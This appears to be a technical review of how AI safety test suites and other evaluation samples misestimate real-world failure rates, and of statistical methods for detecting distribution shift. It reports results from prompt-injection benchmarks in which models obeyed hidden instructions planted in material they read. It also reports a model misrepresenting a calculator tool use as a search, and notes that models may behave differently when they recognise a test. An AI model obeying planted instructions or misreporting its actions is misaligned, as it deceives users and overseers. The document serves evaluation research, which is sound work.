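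These bounds assume independent items. Kaur points to Anthropic's model card for its Claude 2 chatbot, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. In four cases, the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That implies a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts, but the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses.

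The bounds also apply only to the distribution the items came from. Kaur supposes that a model fails only on one kind of case, which almost never occurs in the suite but makes up nearly all of deployment. The model will pass the suite and fail almost every user. A clean result on one distribution therefore places no limit on the failure rate on another unless the developer assumes some link between them.

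One possible link is a limit on how different the two distributions are. Suppose that a share u of deployment cases is of kinds the suite does not contain, and that every other kind is at most c times as common in deployment as in the suite. If b is the bound from the suite, then

deployment failure rate ≤ c × b + u

With c = 5 and u = 3%, a clean result gives a bound of 5.9% on 520 items, 3.7% on 2,100 and 3.0% on 100,000. More items reduce the first term almost to zero, but they do not affect u. The developer usually has to guess both c and u, because the suite contains no information about either.

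### How suites differ from real use

Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another suite of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against one another but about 0.06 against the real queries. She concludes that the two suites cover a narrow and partly redundant range of prompts. The redundancy claim is doubtful because, on other measures, the suites were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

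Kaur acknowledges that a suite of attacks should differ from ordinary traffic. Her comparison shows that the suites do not represent everyday use, but they might still resemble the misuse and deliberate attacks that also occur in deployment. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing suites. Similarity scores also do not measure the size of the error in a failure rate, since a model may fail equally often on very different texts.

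Suites also differ in which harms they emphasise. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, found that the prompts in five open safety benchmarks formed distinct clusters by meaning. One benchmark concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. Enlarging either by its original method would presumably add more prompts of the kind it already has.

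Larger reviews suggest that new benchmarks tend to resemble old ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known kinds of harm, with prompts fixed in advance. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks for agents, which are models that act by using software tools. In 34 of them, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated imitation of a real environment. Nine benchmarks study the dangers of several agents interacting, but all nine use sandboxes and give the agents only a limited set of tools, so they would miss a weakness that appears only outside such a setting.

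### Weighting scores by how common each request is

Many suites test each category of harm separately and don't weight their overall scores by how often users make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests in each category that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in practice. They illustrate this with published refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, and the frequency of each category in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024.

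| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column follows the paper's formula. The paper's own figures, about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, do not match that formula and put the two categories in the opposite order.

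The model fails to refuse 10.4% of these requests when each category has equal weight, and 15.4% when the weights are based on real use. The rate rises mostly because sexual content is common in real use. Adding more test prompts in every category would make the 10.4% more precise but would not close the gap between the two figures.

Reweighting is a form of importance weighting and similarly assumes that the prompts within each category resemble what users ask. Test prompts about sexual content may be more explicit than typical requests, in which case the true share of refusals would be lower. An unrefused request may also be harmless, and the formula counts an answer about explosives the same as a piece of erotica. The weights may be skewed too, because they come from people who accepted free access to ChatGPT in exchange for publishing their conversations. Reweighting is still better than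 equal weights for estimating how often something happens, but severity needs a separate judgement.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a theoretical reason to expect equally weighted tests to overstate how well a model serves its users. He compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where a longer span represents a wider gap in what the model knows. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. A suite that tests each span equally often would therefore understate the gaps that users meet. Testing each span a hundred times would make the 5-metre estimate more precise without correcting this. Doubling the number of supports halves both averages but leaves their ratio unchanged. The argument assumes that use is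 spread evenly along the bridge. Users who mostly ask questions that the model was built to answer will meet fewer gaps than this.

### Whether rankings survive

A suite that misestimates failure rates may still rank models correctly. If it detects half of every model's failures, models that fail 4% and 8% of the time in deployment will score 2% and 4%. A larger suite is then useful, because small differences between models are hard to detect. Kaur calculates that a test with 520 items per model has only a 23% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1%. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 items per model.

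Safety suites can rank the same models differently. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent benchmarks. AgentHarm asks the agent to carry out harmful tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent plant hidden instructions in material it reads, and ODCV-Bench pressures it to break rules to reach a target. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Grok 4.20 had the worst score on AgentHarm and the best on AgentDojo.

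Within AgentDojo, by contrast, rankings were similar across four simulated workplaces, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. Someone who added more workplaces would probably see the same ranking and might take that as confirmation that the ranking holds in general.

Some disagreement is legitimate, because the benchmarks test different risks. But AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test whether models obey hidden instructions, and their results are harder to reconcile. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed the hidden instructions in every AgentDojo case and in none of the 50 InjecAgent cases. For these models, a clean result on InjecAgent did not predict a clean result on AgentDojo. InjecAgent also had little effect on the overall ranking, because ten of the 12 models scored zero. Li and colleagues take the consistency across workplaces as evidence that the AgentDojo failures are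 genuine, but a fault in how they ran or scored the benchmark could also have produced that consistency.

Scoring errors can persist at any sample size. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 small language models on five suites, with 741,312 evaluations. Four of the suites score answers 0 if harmful, 0.5 if ambiguous and 1 if safe. Small models often produce irrelevant or garbled text, so the main judge rated 55% of HarmBench answers ambiguous in a 16-model comparison. The researchers recalculated the rankings with ambiguous answers counted as safe, counted as harmful, given partial credit or left out. On HarmBench, models' ranks varied by about seven places on average across these methods.

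Rankings shifted substantially on the three largest of these four suites, including SALAD-Bench with 21,318 prompts. They were most stable on Simple Safety Tests, which has 100 short and obviously dangerous prompts, because only 6% of answers were ambiguous. A stable ranking on such easy prompts may not predict much about harder ones. The instability is less of a concern for larger models, which received far fewer ambiguous ratings. Even so, the comparison shows that having tens of thousands of prompts does not make up for an unclear scoring rule.

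### Evaluations built from deployment traffic

The most direct remedy is to draw the test cases from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers took a random sample of conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the actual rates.

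They also compared their method with Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI evaluation that uses real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. Both sets of prompts came from real traffic, so the result suggests that realistic wording is not enough if the selection of cases is skewed. However, the result rests on at most 27 comparisons, because Challenging Prompts covers nine kinds of content and the study covers three releases.

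For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate had not changed from the previous model. It beat that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories, though it did so in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

The simulation's worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product. If the software had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Running more conversations through the same test software would have made the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

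The sample was not fully representative either, because it left out business customers, users who did not let OpenAI use their data, and conversations with attached files. Traffic also changes over time, and misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models.

Outside researchers cannot see a company's private traffic, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations per model. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, better than chance but a weak basis for a release decision. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's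 AI Security Institute, both use deployment data to check how realistic their evaluations are.

Researchers do not appear to have enlarged a safety suite step by step from its own sources and compared its results at each size with the failure rate in deployment. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* comes closest, but it deals with the precision of benchmark scores, not with how well they match real use. The case that larger suites share the problem therefore rests on arithmetic and on comparisons between suites of fixed size. A company with access to its own traffic could run the experiment by estimating the deployment failure rate from a random sample and checking suites of increasing size against it.

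### What an unrepresentative suite can do

Many suites are designed to find failures rather than estimate how often they occur. A representative sample is inefficient for that purpose. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards. This sample is also skewed, but the developer chose the skew and knows its size, so weighting can remove the bias.

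A few attempts by skilled testers can also reveal more than thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur imagines people trying to make a model misbehave in a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. To lower the odds as much, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure if dangerous models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. Her figures are illustrative, and she notes that almost no laboratory reports how often its testers succeed against a model known to be dangerous. A campaign also counts as a single trial, however many prompts it contains, because testers base each prompt on the replies to earlier ones.

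A single reproduced failure is informative however the tester found it. If a model twice gives working instructions for a weapon, it is capable of doing so, and no number of clean results on other prompts can change that. One failure is weaker evidence about the failure rate. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the rate is p or that it is half of p, and asks whether one failure in 520 items is stronger evidence than none. Below a p of about 0.13%, the single failure is stronger, and at 0.01% it carries about 26 times as much information. At 1%, the clean result is stronger by a factor of 1.4, but both results favour the lower rate, because a rate of 1% should produce about five failures in 520 items.

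### Choosing and training models with the suite

A skewed suite can lead developers to release a worse model if they use it to choose between versions. As with skewed validation data, a larger suite makes them more likely to pick the version that does best on the kinds of items in the suite, even if it does worse in deployment. Adding only the easiest items can make that mistake even more likely.

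Training on prompts like those in the suite is riskier. A model may learn to refuse a familiar wording while still answering the same request in the past tense or in another language. The suite's failure rate then falls by more than the failure rate in deployment, which widens the gap between them. Kaur treats avoiding this problem as a separate condition that a suite has to meet. Yu and colleagues make a similar point with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

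Holding back part of the suite for testing offers little protection if the items come from shared templates. When developers randomly divide 40,000 items from 40 templates between training and testing, every template will almost certainly appear in both parts. The model can then do well on the test items by recognising templates it has already seen. Keeping whole templates out of training makes the test harder, and keeping out whole sources makes it harder still, but neither tests the model on kinds of cases missing from every source.

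## How to detect that added data is not helping

A random held-out split of a skewed sample cannot reveal the skew, however large the split is, because the training and held-out data come from the same source. To find out how a model performs on the target distribution, a developer needs information from outside the sample.

### Learning curves with a second test set

A developer with some labelled target cases can plot two learning curves, one for the original source and one for the target. The developer first builds nested subsets of the training data, each twice as large as the one before, then trains the same kind of model on each subset with several random seeds. Every model is scored on a fixed test set from the source and another from the target.

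| Score on new cases from the same source | Score on target cases | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Improves | The extra data are helping |
| Improves | Stays flat | The source has little more to teach about the target |
| Improves | Gets worse | The model has picked up a misleading cue, or the validation data favour the wrong version |
| Gets worse | Gets worse | Double descent, bad labels or a fault in training |

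When the ID and OOD performance curves diverge, the developer should check how the models were selected before concluding that the added data is the cause. In the tabular study by Rubachev and colleagues, the declines appeared when models were selected on ID validation data but not when they were selected on OOD validation data. The target cases used for selection must be different from the ones used for scoring.

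A small target sample can detect only large changes. Suppose exactly one of two models is right on 10% of target cases. Detecting a five-point difference in accuracy with 80% power then takes about 300 target cases, and a two-point difference takes about 2,000. The same numbers apply within each subgroup. If a subgroup makes up a tenth of the target, a random sample would need about 3,000 cases to include 300 of its members, so sampling the subgroup separately takes fewer cases.

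A fitted curve can also help predict what more data would achieve. Rubachev and colleagues fitted theirs with

error = a × (n/10,000)^(−b) + c

where n is the number of training cases, b sets how fast the error falls and c is the level it approaches. On the weather task b was 0.18, so each doubling of the data removed about 12% of the error above c. On most tasks, one value of b fitted all nine methods nearly as well as separate values did, which suggests that a developer could use a cheap model to judge whether a source is worth enlarging. But c combines irreducible noise with any lasting error from the skew. The fitted curve also cannot rise, so it would hide harm that the plotted points reveal.

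### Replacement tests

When new cases come from another source, a learning curve shows the combined effect of sample size and composition. A replacement test separates the two by holding the total size fixed while changing the mix of sources. It requires a record of each case's source and a labelled test set from the target distribution.

Suppose that a model trained on 10,000 cases from hospital A is right on 80% of target cases. Replacing half of the training cases with cases from hospital B lowers this to 77%, which shows the effect of composition at a fixed sample size. Doubling the half-and-half mixture to 20,000 cases then raises accuracy to 79%. A developer who had simply added 10,000 cases from B to the original sample would have seen a one-point loss and might have concluded that B's data made little difference.

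Shen and colleagues ran the most extreme form of this test by replacing a hospital's entire training set with 1,500 patients from another. Using data from hospital 199 raised the AUC at hospital 73 by 0.06 but lowered it at hospital 338 by 0.04. The effects of the swaps were similar across model types, with a correlation of 0.76 between boosted trees and logistic regression and 0.47 between boosted trees and a neural network. A quick test with logistic regression can therefore help screen sources, though less reliably if the final model is a neural network.

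The gain at hospital 73 also shows how a replacement test can mislead. Only 1.9% of the hospital's patients died, compared with 5% to 10% at the others, so its training set contained about 29 deaths and the replacement set probably contained at least 75. The replacement therefore increased the number of informative cases even though the total size stayed fixed. The hospital's test set of 400 would also contain only about eight deaths, too few to measure a change of 0.06 reliably. A fairer test would hold the number of deaths fixed as well as the total size.

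### Leaving out one source at a time

With more than two sources, a developer can remove each in turn, retrain, and see how the score on the target changes. If the score rises without a source, that source was probably harmful. Adding data from the remaining sources to keep the total size constant separates the effect of composition from the effect of size. The test can miss the value of redundant sources. If two hospitals supply the same rare kind of patient, removing either one may not change the score, even though removing both would lower it.

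A developer with no target data can test on the omitted source as a stand-in for a new hospital. Suppose leaving out each of five hospitals in turn gives accuracies of 71%, 84%, 86%, 88% and 90%. The average is 84%, but with only five results, a 95% prediction range for a sixth hospital runs from about 61% to 100%. More patients from the same five hospitals would barely narrow it. The range also holds only if the sixth hospital resembles the others as much as they resemble one another. If all five are large teaching hospitals, the test provides little evidence about accuracy in rural clinics.

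### Source classifiers and two-sample tests

A source classifier needs no outcome labels. The developer mixes equal numbers of inputs from the sample and the target, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and tests it on inputs held out from both. An accuracy near 50% means the classifier did no better than guessing. With 1,000 held-out inputs, chance alone gives about 47% to 53%. If the best possible classifier reaches 60%, the two distributions overlap by 80%.

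A two-sample test asks whether two sets of inputs could plausibly have come from the same distribution. One common test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of any two inputs:

MMD² = average similarity within the sample + average similarity within the target − 2 × average similarity between them

If the three averages are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, MMD² is 0.20. To test whether this difference could be due to chance, the analyst pools the inputs, reassigns them at random to two groups and recalculates MMD² many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The result depends on the kernel, since a kernel that compares overall brightness may miss a difference in fine texture.

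Either approach can detect a trivial difference if there is enough data. With a million cases from each source, a difference of 0.01 standard deviations in one measurement is about seven standard errors from zero, though it would hardly affect most models. The size of the difference is therefore more informative than the p-value.

Tests that use only the inputs can also miss a difference that matters, because the relation between inputs and outcome can change while the inputs look the same. An analyst with labels from both populations can test that relation too. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides separate tests for changes in the inputs, the outcomes and the relation between them, with statistics for comparing the sizes of these changes. But adding outcomes does not always help. When Shen and colleagues also gave their source classifier each patient's outcome,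 its score was no better at predicting how well a model would transfer.

### When image size gives the source away

A source classifier's accuracy may be weak evidence about the content of the data, as a study of web images illustrates. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, trained three networks to tell which of three large collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp) an image came from. The networks were right 84% to 87% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In earlier work that the paper cites, 20 human experts scored 45.4% on the same task, while a network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%.

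The collections differ in image resolution, and resizing every image to a standard size leaves faint traces of its original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou tested the trained networks on artificial textures with no recognisable content. At 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp. At 640 by 640, a size more typical of CC, they assigned about half to CC.

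The researchers then shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the standard 224 by 224, which weakened the traces. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. Some of that fall may have come from lost image detail, so it does not measure the effect of resolution exactly. Accuracy stayed far above chance, so the collections still differed in detectable ways, possibly including traces that survived the resizing.

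To measure differences in content, Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images by their DINOv2 features, without using source labels. DINOv2 is an image model trained to represent different crops of a picture similarly. The groups matched the three sources for only 47% of the images. Among the images that did match, those from CC tended to show people and indoor scenes, those from DataComp showed products and logos, and those from YFCC showed outdoor scenes.

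The 47% figure could understate the difference in content, because clustering finds the largest groupings in the data, which may not match the collections. A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features identified the source 67% of the time. It may also have used traces of resolution, since such a classifier could tell original images from artificially sharpened copies 77% of the time in a separate test.

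A dog detector could work equally well on all three collections even though a network can tell them apart, because an image's resolution does not affect whether it shows a dog. The study did not train a model for any such task, so it does not show that the difference is harmless. Resolution would matter if most of the dogs came from one collection, since a model could then use it as a spurious cue, as the chest X-ray networks seem to have done with traces of the hospital. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a shift while a model is in use does not show how the shift affects the model. They propose reproducing the observed shift in older labelled data and measuring how much worse the model does there.

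### Splitting a drop in performance

When a model does worse on the target, the remedy depends on whether the inputs or their relation to the outcome changed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, provide a method for dividing the drop between these causes. It needs labelled cases from both populations, but the target sample can be too small to train a new model. The procedure has four steps:

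1. Train a classifier to estimate the probability that an input came from the target rather than the training population, correcting for any difference in sample size.
2. Weight held-out training cases by their probability of coming from the target, and target cases by their probability of coming from the training population. Both weighted sets then represent a "shared" population, made up mostly of inputs that are common in both.
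3. Calculate the model's average error on the training population, on the weighted training cases, on the weighted target cases, and on the target population.
4. Subtract each average from the next to get three parts of the drop.

The part of the performance drop between the training population and the weighted training cases comes from familiar cases that are harder for the model and more common in the target. The part between the weighted training cases and the weighted target cases comes from a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, because the weighting has matched their inputs. The last part, between the weighted target cases and the full target population, comes from inputs that were rare or absent in training.

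The next table gives the three parts, in percentage points, for the paper's examples. The first three models predict whether a person has a job, and the last two classify land use from satellite images.

| Training data and target | Familiar but harder cases | Changed relation | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, used in Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to 25, used on all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
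| Too many people up to 25, used on all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, trained to make the two periods look alike | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the first example, the researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. Restoring it raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. This confirms that the method can identify a known kind of shift, but an analyst who did not know the cause would still have to guess which variable was missing.

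The last two rows show why a source classifier is a poor guide on its own. Training the network to represent old and new images in the same way nearly removed the loss caused by differences in inputs. But it also changed the relation between the learned features and the labels, which caused a new loss, so the network did no better on new images than the ordinary one.

The split between "familiar but harder" and "unfamiliar" cases is an imperfect guide to whether new data is needed. A large "unfamiliar" part suggests collecting new data, but in the third example, where that part was the largest, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two kinds of case can be arbitrary.

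The method can also understate the effect of a changed relation. Suppose 10% of the training population and 50% of the target population are over 60. The model's error rate for younger people is 10% in both populations, but for older people it is 30% in training and 40% in the target. The total error rises from 12% to 25%. If the relation had not changed, the target error would be 20%, so the change adds five percentage points. The method attributes only 2.1 points to it, because older people make up only about a fifth of the shared population.

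The method does not work if the two populations have no inputs in common. It also applies only to average losses, so it cannot explain a fall in worst-group accuracy.

### How common a changed relation is

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to census and traffic data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* to build a benchmark called WhyShift. They found 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. In most of these pairs (the paper gives both 80% and 87.2%), a changed relation between the inputs and the outcome accounted for most of the drop. They suspect this is because tables often omit variables that affect the outcome, whereas a photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. The count covers only large drops, so it does not show what usually causes smaller ones.

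An income model trained on California data was right for 81.7% of people there and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. Adding a variable for how well each person spoke English cut the gap from 10.3 points to 2.1. More California records without that variable would probably not have done so.

Liu and colleagues also show how to find where the relation between inputs and labels has changed. They train one model on each population, weight both towards the shared population, and fit a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagree. For Puerto Rico, the tree identified graduates who worked at least 35 hours a week in fields such as management, finance and law. A developer who can afford a few hundred new labels could concentrate them on such a group.

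*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) gives more detailed explanations than earlier methods, with confidence intervals, but still needs the two populations to have overlapping inputs. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups with a large drop in performance and estimates how much of the drop comes from a change in the inputs and how much from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. An expert has to decide in advance how large a subgroup and a drop must be to matter.

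*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) trains two classifiers to identify which source a case came from, one using inputs alone and the other using inputs and outcomes. If knowing the outcome helps, the relation between inputs and outcomes must differ between the sources. The gap between the two classifiers' held-out losses estimates the size of that difference. In tests on 202 pairs of datasets, this measure perfectly separated concept shift from covariate shift. However, a large change in the relation might have little effect on a particular model.

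### Estimating accuracy without target labels

Labels are often the most expensive part of a target sample, so researchers have tried to predict OOD accuracy without them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses agreement, the share of cases on which two neural networks give the same answer. When the networks' ID and OOD accuracies lie on a straight line, their ID and OOD agreement tends to lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires only inputs, so a developer can fit the line without target labels and use it to estimate a network's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy.

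Suppose the line for agreement has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2 on the probit scale. A network with 90% ID accuracy is at 1.28 on that scale. The line converts this to 0.83, which corresponds to an estimated OOD accuracy of about 80%.

The method fails if the networks share a mistake. If they have all learned to recognise cows by the grass, they may agree that a camel on grass is a cow, so agreement will be high even though accuracy is low. Agreement is calculated without the target labels, so it would not change if every one of them were reversed.

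A developer can check whether the points for agreement form a line and reject the estimate if they do not. Passing this check does not guarantee that accuracy follows the same line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) lists Camelyon17 and the question-answering dataset SearchQA as cases where the line for accuracy does not hold. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) concludes that neither line holds under every kind of shift.

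The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that a changed relation between inputs and outcome is one reason source accuracy can fail to predict target accuracy. Across many models, a straight line relating the two accuracies accounted for 84% of the variance in target accuracy when only the age mix had changed, but for 19% when a model trained in California was used in Puerto Rico. However, the fit was not always worse where the changed relation explained more of the drop in accuracy. The line accounted for 51% of the variance in a taxi dataset where the changed relation explained the whole drop, and for only 4% in an accident dataset where it explained 60%.

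### A small random sample from the target

The most dependable check is a small random sample of target cases with trusted labels. Suppose a developer claims that a chatbot fails in 2% of conversations, on the basis of a large test suite, and that the true rate in deployment is 4%. The number of random conversations needed to reject the claim with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

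n = [(1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 480

The developer would reject the claim after finding 16 or more failures in 480 conversations. That would happen about 80% of the time if the true failure rate were 4%, and 3.5% of the time if it were 2%. Distinguishing 3% from 2% would take about 1,750 conversations, and distinguishing 0.4% from 0.2% would take about 4,900. The conversations must be independent, so 480 from a handful of users would not be enough.

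The sample can also be used to estimate the data defect correlation. Suppose the chatbot had a million conversations last month, of which 50,000 came from volunteers in a testing programme. Reviewers find failures in 2% of the volunteers' conversations, and in 19 of 480 drawn at random from the full million, or about 4%. Rearranging Meng's formula gives

ρ = (0.02 − 0.04) / (√(0.95/0.05) × 0.196) ≈ −0.023

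The 50,000 conversations therefore estimate the failure rate about as accurately as 96 random ones would, which is fewer than the developer has just drawn. The estimate of ρ is rough because the random sample is compatible with a true rate from 2.5% to 6%, which puts ρ between about −0.007 and −0.04.

The result also applies only to the failure rate, because data quality, as Meng stresses, depends on the purpose of a study. If the programme grows, the developer should compare the two failure rates again rather than rely on ρ, which can rise even when the gap between the rates stays the same.

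### Prediction-powered inference

Checking conversations by hand is expensive, but an automatic judge can rate many more of them cheaply. Prediction-powered inference combines the two by using the trusted labels to correct the judge's average:

estimate = judge's average on many target cases + average of (trusted label − judge's rating) on a few

Suppose the judge flags 5% of 100,000 random conversations. On the 480 that people also checked, it missed two failures and raised seven false alarms. The correction is (2 − 7)/480, or about −1 percentage point, which lowers the estimate to about 4%.

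The variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(judge's rating)/N + Var(trusted label − judge's rating)/n

where N is the number of conversations the judge rated and n is the number people checked. With this judge, the 95% margin is about 1.2 points, compared with 1.75 for the 480 trusted labels alone. It would take about 1,020 trusted labels without the judge to get the same margin. Having the judge rate more conversations would hardly help, because the second term depends on the number of trusted labels, and even an unlimited number of ratings would be worth no more than about 1,030.

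A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If it wrongly flagged 5% of conversations, the margin would be wider than with the trusted labels alone. Multiplying the judge's ratings in both parts of the formula by a suitable factor below one limits this problem.

Both sets of conversations must also come from the target population. If the 100,000 came from the volunteers, the estimate would be off by any difference between the judge's average on the volunteers' conversations and its average on the target population's. If the 480 came from the volunteers too, the method would give a precise estimate of the volunteers' failure rate instead of the target population's.

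### Comparing the sources of an evaluation suite

Developers who cannot sample from deployment can still check whether a test suite's result depends on where its items came from. Suppose a suite has 400 items from each of five sources, and a model's failure rates on them are 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 2.5% and 6%, averaging 2.4%. If the sources were equally difficult, the standard deviation of these rates would be about 0.8 percentage points by chance, but it is actually 2.2.

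Treating all 2,000 items as independent would give a margin of 0.7 points, but treating the five sources as a random draw from all possible sources gives 2.7 points. Ten times as many items from the same sources would narrow the second margin only to about 2.5 points, so the developer would learn more from a sixth source.

Tracking whether new items reveal new kinds of failure is also useful. Suppose the suite draws on five sources and has produced 60 failures of 14 kinds, six of which have occurred only once. A rule developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of failures, which here gives 10%. The rule therefore predicts about two failures of new kinds in the next 20 from these sources. If 20 failures from a sixth source include nine of new kinds, the original five were missing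 something that enlarging them would probably not have revealed.

The number of kinds of failure depends on how finely the developer categorises them, so the developer should choose the categories before the new results arrive. A source that reveals no new kinds of failure is only weak reassurance if its categories or prompts came from earlier sources.
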